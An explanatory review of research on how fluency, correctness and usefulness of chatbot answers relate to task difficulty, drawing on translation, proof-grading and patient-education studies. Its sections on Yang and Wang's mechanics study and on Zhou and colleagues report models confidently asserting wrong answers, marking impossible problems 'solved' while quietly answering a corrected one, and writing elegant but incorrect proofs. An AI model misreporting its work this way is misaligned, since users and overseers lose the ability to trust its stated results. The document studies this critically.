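# Why AI answers can read better while becoming less useful on harder tasks

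## What do fluency, usefulness and difficulty mean, and how are they scored?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions, summarise documents, write code and explain medical results. The models learn from very large amounts of human writing, so they produce grammatical, well-organised prose on almost any subject. That prose can still be wrong, and researchers in translation, health communication and AI evaluation have built separate scores for how well a text reads and whether it is correct.

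Two invented answers show why. Suppose a medical test catches 90% of the people who have a disease. An easy question is how many of 100 sick people the test will catch. A model's answer is "The test will catch about ninety of them. It finds nine out of ten sick people, so it will miss about ten." For a harder question, suppose also that 1% of women have the disease and that the test flags 9% of healthy women. The question is how likely a randomly chosen woman is to be ill if she tests positive. The model's answer is "There is a ninety percent chance that she is ill. The test finds nine out of ten sick people, so she should start treatment."

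The two answers have the same shape, tone and length, and only the answer to the easy question is right. Among 1,000 women, the test would flag 9 of the 10 who are ill and about 89 of the 990 who are well, so a woman with a positive result has roughly a 9% chance of being ill. (Today's leading models solve this textbook problem. It stands in here for whatever a given model still gets wrong.)

### The terms

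Fluency is how smoothly and naturally a text reads, whether or not it is true. Coherence is how logically each statement follows from the last, and readability is how easy the text is to read. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) found three meanings of readability in earlier research: the difficulty of the words and sentences, the organisation of the text (including its coherence), and a mixture of textual features and the information the text carries. Two studies that report "readability" may therefore have measured different things.

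Correctness is whether an answer is right when checked against ground truth, such as a reference answer, a program that runs, or an observed outcome. This check does not depend on the impression the text makes. Actionable usefulness is whether a person can take the right next step by relying on the answer. The model's second answer is neither correct nor useful, but an answer can have one quality without the other. "The positive predictive value is 0.09" would have been correct, but most patients would have had no idea what to do next.

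People, reward models and AI judges all evaluate answers in this research. A human rating is a score or preference that a person gives after reading an answer. A reward model is a model trained on such preferences to score answers automatically, and developers use its scores to train another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. All three kinds of evaluator can show style bias, a preference for length, formatting or a confident tone regardless of content. An evaluator's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts as right.

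### Three ways to score fluency

The oldest method is to count. J. Peter Kincaid and his team developed the Flesch-Kincaid grade level for the US Navy in 1975, and it estimates the American school grade a reader needs in order to understand a text. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, give the formula as

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

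The model's first answer above has 22 words, 2 sentences and 26 syllables, so its score is 0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × 1.18 − 15.59, or about 2.6. The second has 24 words, 2 sentences and 28 syllables, which gives about 2.9. Both scores are near third grade. The formula uses only counts of words, sentences and syllables, so the scores can't reflect that one of the answers would send a healthy woman into treatment.

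Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4; at one half it would be 2. Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent text, reasoning that natural sentences are predictable. It is a poor guide to correctness, even for the model that computes it. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied compact decoder-only Transformers, the family of designs behind most chatbots. They proved that if such a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model gets wrong.

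The remaining method is to ask a person or a language model to rate the text. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) had language models rate 60 summaries of ten scientific papers that people had already rated for reading ease from 1 to 5. The best prompt told the model to assume an adult reader, ignore readability formulas and give a score with a reason. The Flesch-Kincaid grade correlated with the human ratings at only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The five language models reached between 0.45 and 0.56. Formulas can overrate the difficulty of a text that explains its technical terms. One summary used "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and immediately explained it as a very serious lung disease. Human readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, while most of the formulas placed it at college level or above.

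Belem and colleagues reached a similar ranking across five collections of English texts, with AI judges at the top and correlations as high as 0.73. One automatic readability scorer did worse than simple word counts, perhaps because nearly all the texts were clear and grammatical and it put them in the same class. This problem matters more as models improve, because a fluency score cannot separate good answers from bad ones when every answer scores well.

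### Where the fluency scores disagree

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, scored abstracts from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The abstracts run from 1987 to 2024, a long record on which to compare scoring methods. The average Flesch Reading Ease score, where higher means easier, fell from about 24 to about 13, and the other classical formulas also pointed to harder text. Six AI judges, each given three different prompts, rated the abstracts' readability as roughly constant until 2022 and clearly higher after that.

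Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that the judges respond to the surface polish that AI writing assistants add, and the timing fits, since these assistants became widely available in late 2022. But none of their five families of measures includes human ratings of the abstracts, and the human readers in the study by Cachola and colleagues agreed more with AI judges than with formulas. The NeurIPS result therefore shows that the choice of measure can reverse the trend, but not which measure was closer to a human reader's experience.

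Perplexity was an even worse measure of fluency in an experiment with deliberately manipulated models, reported in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used prompting, further training and steering (altering the numbers inside a model while it writes) to push small open models to write about a chosen concept, such as carrots. An AI judge scored each text's fluency from 0 to 2, and its score matched the researchers' own on 1,004 of 1,188 samples. Across 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0.

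The texts show why perplexity had zero correlation with judged fluency. Some steered models fell into loops ("If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot"), which are highly predictable and so have low perplexity, but are not fluent. Models with further training wrote ornate, original sentences that were fluent but hard to predict. A much cruder measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated with judged fluency at 0.81 because it detects repetition. Leading chatbots seldom get stuck in loops, so these figures may not apply to them. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the word-variety measure would be as sensitive to subtler faults.

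### Separate scores for meaning and for action

Long before chatbots, translation researchers dealt with smooth but wrong text by rating each sentence separately for fluency and adequacy. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002), written for a US evaluation of Arabic and Chinese translation, had judges rate fluency first, from 1, "Incomprehensible", to 5, "Flawless English". They then saw a trusted reference translation and rated adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's meaning the candidate translation kept, from 1 for none to 5 for all. Showing the reference second kept it from influencing the fluency score. Judges had about 30 seconds for both ratings and were told to give their first reaction. Current practice still separates the two qualities. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) has evaluators score accuracy and fluency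 out of 100 each, and defines fluency as naturalness "regardless of accuracy".

In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy and fluency rise together across a whole collection of translations but trade off against each other among translations of the same passage. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data reverses within the groups. It could happen simply because easy passages get translations that are both accurate and fluent, while hard passages get translations that are poor on both measures. Among translations of one hard passage, the most fluent may still be the one that left out a detail.

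A text can be adequate, in that it keeps all of its meaning, without helping anyone act. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), which scores understandability and actionability separately. According to AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, material is understandable when people with varied backgrounds and levels of health literacy can process and explain its key messages, and actionable when they can identify what they can do. For printed material, a rater answers "agree" or "disagree" to 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability. Each score is the percentage of applicable items that the rater agrees with. In an example from AHRQ's scoring guide, a leaflet that earns agreement on 12 of 15 applicable understandability items scores 80%. A leaflet can score well on one measure and badly on the other, as AI-written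 patient material sometimes does.

AHRQ states that PEMAT does not assess accuracy and, in the scoring guide, tells raters to set aside anything they already know about the subject. The invented answer that told a woman to start treatment names a clear next step, and it would lose no PEMAT points for naming the wrong one. Measuring actionable usefulness as defined above therefore requires both a PEMAT-style score and a check of correctness. İlgen and Hattab (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, compared six common automatic measures, including Flesch-Kincaid, and found that none covers actionability.

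### Hard for whom?

Difficulty is how likely a stated group of people or models is to fail a task. The simplest measure for people is the human failure rate, the share who get the task wrong. The model failure rate is the share of models that get it wrong. Other researchers look at source complexity, which covers features of the problem or document itself, such as its length or the number of steps it requires. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) cites work that defines intrinsic complexity as the minimum number of computational steps needed to solve a problem.

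A raw failure rate depends on who happened to take the test, so researchers often borrow a correction from educational testing called item response theory. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used its simplest version, the Rasch model:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%, and when its ability is two units higher, the chance is about 88%. Kordi and colleagues estimated abilities and difficulties together from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. They compared the estimated difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, length and number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak or absent. The number of reasoning steps correlated fairly well with estimated difficulty on one set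 of mathematics problems (0.49) and not at all on another (−0.08).

Models can solve some puzzles that people fail and fail others that most people solve. For *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors wrote 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word, and had three people attempt each. Nobody solved 43 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on the full set, missing about 22. Even if all its misses were among those 43, it solved at least 20 of them. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in word puzzles with spelling constraints: more than 80% of people found words such as "loll" and "illicit", but models missed them more than 92% of the time. Asking a model to estimate a question's difficulty does not solve this problem. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates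 agreed more with one another than with the real difficulty for students, and they tended towards "easy".

Anyone who claims that something happens "on harder tasks" therefore needs to specify how they measure difficulty. People often get the positive-test question wrong, but it is easy for a leading model and takes only a few steps of arithmetic. Difficulty can also mean how hard an answer is for a rater to check, which may differ from how hard it is to produce.

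### Three patterns behind one complaint

People who complain that AI answers sound better than they are may mean any of three patterns. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how the patterns differ.

| Pattern | Fluency, easy to hard tasks | Correctness or usefulness, easy to hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 90 to 70 | 80 to 60 |
| Flat fluency, falling correctness | 90 to 90 | 80 to 40 |
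| Rising fluency, falling usefulness | 85 to 92 | 80 to 40 |

If the gap between fluency and usefulness is constant, answers always read somewhat better than they are, but the writing still gets worse when the content does. A reader who knows this can mark every answer down by the same amount. If fluency stays flat as tasks get harder, an answer to a hard question reads just as well as an answer to an easy one, so the reader can't tell from the writing that the content is worse. If fluency rises while usefulness falls, a reader who trusts the better-written answers will trust the less useful ones. The last two patterns are both forms of decoupling, a weakening or reversal of the link between fluency and correctness or usefulness. Only the third matches the strongest claim, that answers read better while becoming less useful.

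A fluency rating and a percentage of right answers are in different units, so the size of the gap between them means little on its own. The important comparison is how each changes as tasks get harder. Averages can also hide differences between answers at the same difficulty level. Average fluency might stay flat from easy to hard tasks, even though the more fluent answers to a single hard question are more often right. The translation result from Lim and colleagues is a reason to look at both the trend across difficulty levels and the pattern within each level.

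In the strongest pattern, scores rise and usefulness falls as tasks get harder. A scoring method can easily produce the rise by accident. In *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), an automatic score averaged over four models rose from 53.2 on easy tasks to 59.0 on medium and 61.0 on hard ones. The study attributes the rise to its own scoring method, which gave credit for length and structure, because harder tasks drew longer and more structured answers. It did not measure whether anyone could use the answers, so it did not test whether usefulness fell.

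## Does the gap between fluency and correctness widen as tasks get harder?

To tell whether the gap widens, researchers need to know how well each answer reads, whether it is correct, and how hard the task was. Many studies measure correctness at several levels of difficulty and usually find that it falls as tasks get harder, but very few also score the writing. Most claims about fluency on hard tasks are therefore inferences, including those people draw from the best-known study of the subject.

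### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the open BigScience project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to predict text. Others were "shaped-up" models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions, often with RLHF. The results are dated, since none of the models is newer than 2023, but they still frame the debate.

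The questions came from five domains. Models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered multiple-choice science questions from basic to graduate level, and transformed information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. To estimate how hard people would expect each question to be, Zhou and colleagues used the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram and the obscurity of a city. For the transformations they combined text length with the amount of editing needed, and for science they used existing human ratings.

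The researchers then used a survey to convert these features to a scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" about 50, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto about 92. The scale measures how difficult people, mostly non-experts, expect a task to be.

The researchers asked the models each question in 15 wordings and sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant category included refusals, hedges and text that didn't respond to the question, such as an irrelevant continuation of it.

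Correctness fell as difficulty rose for every model. The shaped-up models were right more often than the raw ones, but they were also wrong more often, because they avoided far fewer questions. For GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. Zhou and colleagues tracked this change with the share of failures that are wrong answers:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + avoidant)

In an invented example, an older model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 45 and gets 15 wrong. Of the 60 questions it didn't get right, it answered 15, or 25%, incorrectly rather than avoiding them. A newer model gets 60 right, avoids 4 and gets 36 wrong, so its share is 36 of 40, or 90%. The newer model is more accurate, but it gives users more than twice as many wrong answers.

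Zhou and colleagues found only a few weak correlations between avoidance and question difficulty, and avoidance rarely rose faster than errors did. Refusals therefore gave users little extra protection on hard questions. The models also made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

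Nobody scored the fluency of these answers, and Zhou and colleagues' description of the wrong ones as "seemingly plausible" is their own judgement. If refusals and gibberish count as visible signs of failure, those signs stayed roughly flat while correctness fell. By that proxy, the results fit the second of the three patterns, flat fluency with falling correctness. The study does not show that answers read better as questions got harder.

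### Could people catch the errors?

In a second survey, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was accepting a wrong answer as correct. Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time, but that range covers misjudgements in general, not just wrong answers accepted as correct.

Zhou and colleagues plotted how often people accepted wrong answers as correct against task difficulty. This dangerous mistake was rare enough for people to rely on their own checking only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to check. A long anagram may take an hour to solve, but anyone can compare the letters of a proposed solution with those in the puzzle. Checking a claim about the largest town near an obscure city requires looking it up.

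Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to those questions, even though the models were wrong more often there. This is the study's strongest evidence for a gap that matters to users, because whatever led people to accept answers did not weaken as correctness fell. It may have been fluency, but it may also have been a belief that computers are good at hard sums, or an unwillingness to check the answers. Most participants were not experts, so a chemist might have caught more of the wrong answers to graduate chemistry questions.

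### What later models have changed

The study's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, said the same problems remained in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now two years old. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) argued that obvious fabrications may have become rarer while the remaining errors are as polished as before. The article reports a journalist's impression and doesn't compare easy and hard tasks.

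The evidence on accuracy is better. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) tested five models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6, on 200 competitive programming problems from Codeforces, 200 chess puzzles from Lichess and 200 school mathematics contest problems from the AMC. The difficulty ratings were based on how people had done on the same problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and a chess answer only if it matched the reference exactly.

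On all three sets, the models did worse on problems that people had found harder, as the older models did in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

Leins and colleagues also tried giving the models more chances to answer correctly. In some runs a model criticised and revised its answer, in others it chose the best of three attempts, and in others two copies debated before a third gave the final answer. These methods produced roughly two to four times as much text, and the largest average gain on any benchmark was 4.6 percentage points. The gain did not grow with difficulty.

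The fall in accuracy is compatible with all three patterns, because Leins and colleagues didn't measure fluency, and a chess move has none. The gap widened if the explanations accompanying wrong answers read as smoothly as those accompanying right ones, but it may not have widened if the explanations became confused.

### Impossible problems marked as solved

Separately, newer models behave very differently from older ones when they should decline to answer. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version in which a single changed number or assumption made the situation physically impossible.

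One pair concerns a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Under the stated loads, the left end must lift by 3.49 mm. A gauge shows that lift in the valid version, but in the flawed version it shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm, which contradicts the rest of the problem. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million, so there is little doubt about which problems were impossible.

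The prompt gave no warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer.

Four models handled the flawed beam problem differently. GPT-6-Astra calculated that the end lifts, noted the contradiction and chose "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also noted the contradiction, but it ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and chose "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 confidently reached the wrong conclusion, writing that the gauge "directly confirms the left end remains in contact". Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and based its whole answer on it.

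Yang and Wang sorted the failures to reject into three classes. In "noted" failures, the reply states the flaw but still reports a solution. In "misjudged" failures, it includes a check that should reveal the flaw but reaches the wrong conclusion. In "unexamined" failures, it contains no check. Two AI models labelled 232 failures without knowing which model had written them, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But no human expert checked the labels, and Yang and Wang settled on the three classes after seeing where the AI labellers disagreed.

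Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at mechanics did not guarantee skill at rejecting flawed problems. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Counting refusals alone would have credited it for caution unrelated to the flaws.

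In the study, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 went on to answer a corrected problem. An engineer who read the whole reply would notice the change and might find it helpful. A program that read only the status would treat the problem as solved, and in five of the 11 cases the correction appeared only in the prose. The text of these replies was more reliable than the status, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about AI writing. Sonnet 5 fits that complaint better, since it misjudged 14 of the 30 flawed problems after making the check that should have exposed the flaws.

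The rates also depended on when Yang and Wang ran the test and on what the answer form allowed. They began a rerun with four models about a day later. They also tried a form that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but did not tell the model to look for defects.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, first run | Rejected, rerun | Rejected, rerun with "flawed" option | Valid problems solved in rerun, without and with the option |
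|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 and 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 and 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 and 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 and 7 of 16 |

Sonnet 5 was tested on fewer problems in the rerun because the researchers reached a usage limit. Opus 5 rejected 26 and 29 flawed problems in two earlier runs, then only 12. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model or its results vary that much between runs. The new form raised the rejection rate for flawed problems to nearly 100% for all four models, but three of them solved fewer valid problems correctly. So some of what looks like bluffing happens because the old form gives a model no good way to report a defect.

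The study's comparison of easier and harder problems runs against the idea of a widening gap. Yang and Wang used 30 main pairs of problems that combine two kinds of mechanical behaviour, and 20 easier pairs of standard, single-topic problems. The seven models that were best at the harder material failed to reject 43 of 140 flawed standard problems (31%), but only 13 of 210 flawed harder ones (6%). More than half of their failures on the standard problems lacked any check of the flaw, while none of their failures on the harder ones lacked one. But the two sets contain different types of flaw, and Yang and Wang treat the contrast as descriptive, not as a test. They also did not score the writing, so the study can't be assigned to any of the three patterns. At most it suggests that a false "solved" need not become more common as the mechanics gets harder.

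### A score that rises with difficulty by design

The third pattern requires a score that rises with difficulty. The Skill Automation Feasibility Index in *The AI Skills Shift* did, from 53.2 on easy tasks to 61.0 on hard ones. The index rates how well models perform written versions of 35 workplace skills, from negotiation to programming, based on 1,052 answers to 263 tasks.

The rise appeared in all four models, ranging from 5.4 points for Mistral Large to 9.5 for Qwen 2.5 72B. But all four had the same scorer, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in the scorer.

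That scorer was a set of automatic rules, which the researchers chose because an AI judge might have favoured its own writing. The rules awarded up to 3 points for completeness, 3 for depth, 2 for the quality of the reasoning and 2 as a "difficulty-adjusted bonus". The study names length and structure as causes, which earn points for completeness and reasoning. The bonus is another possible cause, and a more direct one, because it ties the score to the difficulty label.

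The index converts 10 points into 100, so the rise of 7.8 is worth 0.78 of a point on the original scale. If hard tasks earned an average of 0.78 more bonus points than easy ones, the bonus would account for the entire rise. In the most extreme case, every hard answer would receive the full 2 bonus points and every easy answer none. Without the bonus, hard tasks would then score 41.0 against 53.2 for easy ones, a fall of 12.2 points instead of a rise. The bonus's real contribution probably lies between zero and this extreme.

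None of the index's four headings measures correctness, though mathematics tasks could earn extra credit for showing calculations and programming tasks for working code. A long, well-organised wrong answer to a hard question could therefore score higher than a short correct answer to an easy one. To find out how much of the rise is real, researchers would have to remove the bonus, compare answers of similar length and check whether they were right. Without those checks, the index is not evidence that the third pattern exists.

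### Both scores on the same answers

Almost no research from 2025 or 2026 scores fluency and correctness on the same outputs at several levels of difficulty. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) comes closest. It measured whether a model kept to the language of the question, which is a simpler property than fluency. A text can stay in English and still be badly written, but a change of language is a surface feature that a reader would notice at once.

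On English questions, the small model Phi-4-mini-reasoning stayed in English about 100% of the time at every difficulty level, while its accuracy fell from 94% on the easiest problems to 14% on the hardest. But on questions in Telugu, an Indian language, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed in Telugu 99.2% of the time on easy problems but only 11.7% on medium ones. So even this basic surface feature can hold up on harder problems in one language and break down in another. Most research on fluency uses English, which models have had the most training in, so it may make the effect of difficulty look more uniform than it is.

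Mathematical proofs are useful for studying this gap because they need to be both correct and readable. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 382 competition problems that scores proofs for qualities such as conciseness and how easy they are to follow. Models that failed to solve a problem often produced "elegant-looking but incorrect proofs". The researchers worried that these would raise weaker models' quality scores, so they compared two models only on problems that both had solved.

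Excluding incorrect proofs made sense for ranking good ones, but it removed the answers that would show whether proofs stay polished when they are wrong. The remark about elegant wrong proofs supports the flat pattern but doesn't give a rate. Among the remaining correct proofs, most quality scores correlated only weakly with a model's accuracy. Applying the same quality measures to the discarded proofs, and sorting those proofs by difficulty, would provide much of the missing evidence.

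*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) offers weak evidence that wrong proofs don't fool an automatic grader much more often when the problems are harder. It compared the grader with human experts on proofs by 14 models, and the correlation between their grades was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The correlation would probably have dropped more if hard problems produced many more wrong proofs that fooled the grader but not the experts. The evidence is weak because the comparison used each model's average grade, so a proof that scored too high could cancel out one that scored too low.

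*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) looked at individual proofs. Its grader scored 10.8% of them more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low, so it was not lenient overall. When the researchers read 50 of the worst disagreements, they found some proofs that had gained credit for looking complete or for using a sophisticated but faulty framework. The overall rates don't show whether there is a trend with difficulty, but they suggest that polished errors were one of several problems and didn't dominate the grading.

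Evidence on long reports and code is thinner still. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) had an AI judge score reports on 100 research questions. One system earned high scores for coherence and clarity and the lowest for comprehensiveness and insight. That is a difference between systems and not between easy and hard questions, and the study also found that deep analysis and readable prose can go together. For code, Leins and colleagues have the difficulty levels, but their tests check only whether a program works. (Research by Anthropic on "incoherence" in harder tasks can look relevant, but there the word means random variation in a model's errors, not text that is hard to follow.)

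### Research mathematics, where the gap can reverse

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have not published. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models in the first round together solved "maybe eight" problems. The models also produced thousands of pages of what he called "garbage". The article describes answers that cite results as stronger than they are, or that contain crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations. These were convincing wrong answers to very hard questions, though nobody measured how convincing they were.

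The second round had more formal refereeing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that each system had 24 hours and no human help, and that two or three referees read each submission. The third round, in October 2026, went further by scoring correctness and exposition separately. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that thirty experts reviewed the work of five systems on ten problems. A wrong solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank page received zero, so a system had a reason to decline when it could not find a proof. Zhou and colleagues had noted that chatbot training usually did the opposite and penalised answers that hedged.

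A system called ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten research-level problems, and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The other three systems passed four, three and none. A pass allowed for small errors that were easy to fix. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on only four submissions, so at least five of its passing proofs were mathematically acceptable but not perfectly explained. These results don't establish a trend, because there was no easier set of problems for comparison, but they do show that hard tasks don't always produce text that reads better than its content deserves.

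Difficulty can also vary within a single answer. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports complaints from several second-round referees that AI solutions explained routine steps in exhausting detail and hurried over the new and interesting ones. One readability score for the whole proof would average both kinds of steps. A mathematician trying to learn from such a proof could read plenty of clear text and still find very little about the step she needed.

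## When is clear text useless to the person who must act on it?

An answer can be clear and correct and still leave the reader with no idea what to do next. A mathematician who can't find the step she needs in a readable proof can try again later, but a patient deciding whether to go to hospital may not be able to wait. Much of the evidence comes from health research, where raters use the PEMAT checklist to score understandability and actionability, and usually treat 70% as acceptable on either scale.

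### Clear answers without a next step

Hang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*, put 30 questions to Doubao, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and ChatGPT-5.5 Instant. A physician and a senior nurse, each with more than ten years' experience of the disease, rated all 90 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The median score was 80% for understandability and 60% for actionability. Even DeepSeek, the best of the three, scored only 67% for actionability.

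Errors don't explain most of that shortfall. The raters recorded 21 faults, including factual errors, fabrications and missing information, so at least 69 of the 90 answers had none. Hang and colleagues conclude that chatbots put information ahead of guidance, and they ask developers to make answers include concrete steps, how often to take them and under what conditions. Some of the missing information also affected what a reader should do. One DeepSeek answer did not mention that people at high risk should consider screening even if they have no symptoms.

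The gap was wider in *Large language models and child mortality* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers entered 25 popular Google searches about five leading causes of death in young children into ChatGPT, Claude, Bing AI and Gemini. Four pediatricians each rated all 100 answers. The median accuracy rating was 4 out of 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median was 0.77 for understandability but 0 for actionability. The answers rarely named a concrete action, broke one down into steps or offered a practical aid such as an example or a tool.

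Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes chatbots fall back on general recommendations, or that the models are poor at turning medical knowledge into instructions. They tested neither explanation, and the chatbots they used date from September 2024.

### Chatbots that scored better

Other teams found chatbots that passed the 70% threshold. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked the three chatbots 20 questions about pulmonary contusion, which is bruising of the lung after a chest injury. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.6) and DeepSeek V4-Pro each had a median actionability of 80%, while Doubao had 58.5%. The final scores came from one senior emergency physician, whose PEMAT ratings agreed well with a second doctor's.

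In *Evaluating large language models using the Type 2 Diabetes Health Education guideline* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), six specialists rated four chatbots' answers to 124 questions from a Chinese guide for patients. ERNIE Bot 4.5 Turbo scored 75% for actionability, while ChatGPT-4.1, Claude 4.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each had a median of 60%.

The largest of these studies, *Cross-platform evaluation of LLM-generated educational texts on cardiac myxoma* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), produced some of the lowest scores. Two raters scored 540 answers from nine chatbots about a rare and usually benign heart tumour. The median score was about 77% for understandability and 20% for actionability. The table shows the range of the chatbots' median scores in each of the five studies.

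| Subject | Answers | Understandability | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esophageal cancer | 90 | 67% to 85.5% | 50% to 67% |
| Child mortality | 100 | 69% to 77% | 0% to 20% |
| Pulmonary contusion | 60 | 73% to 83.5% | 58.5% to 80% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 496 | 83% to 92% | 60% to 75% |
| Cardiac myxoma | 540 | 50% to 84% | 17% to 40% |

Deng and colleagues divided their 60 questions into six topics, from basic facts to diagnosis, surgery and long-term follow-up, and found no significant difference in actionability between them (p = 0.52). The median score was 20% for five topics and 33% for the sixth, which covered causes and genetics. If harder questions simply made answers less actionable, scores should differ between topics. The result is only weak evidence against that effect, because nobody measured how hard the questions were and each topic probably mixed easy and hard ones.

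The same study shows that readable text can also be useful. A statistical grouping of the answers produced three types. The first was short and easy to read, but below average for both information quality and actionability. The second was long, fairly readable and above average on both measures. The third had acceptable information, but was hard to read and gave little guidance. A reader who chose an answer because it was easy to read could therefore get either of the first two types.

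### Did the prompts ask for instructions?

Many of the prompts didn't ask what to do. The child mortality searches included "Birth asphyxia definition" and "When is world prematurity day", and only three of the 25 mentioned treatment or testing. A good answer to the question about World Prematurity Day is a date, which would score zero for actionability. Of the 60 questions about the heart tumour, 44 were yes-or-no, such as "Can cardiac myxoma cause fever?"

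By contrast, several of the lung injury questions asked directly what to do, including which breathing exercises would help recovery and which symptoms meant the patient should return to the emergency department. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ChatGPT scored higher on actionability for questions about lifestyle and behaviour. Newer models alone can't explain the differences between the studies, because the tumour answers date from February 2026 and scored far lower than the diabetes answers Huang and colleagues had collected seven months earlier.

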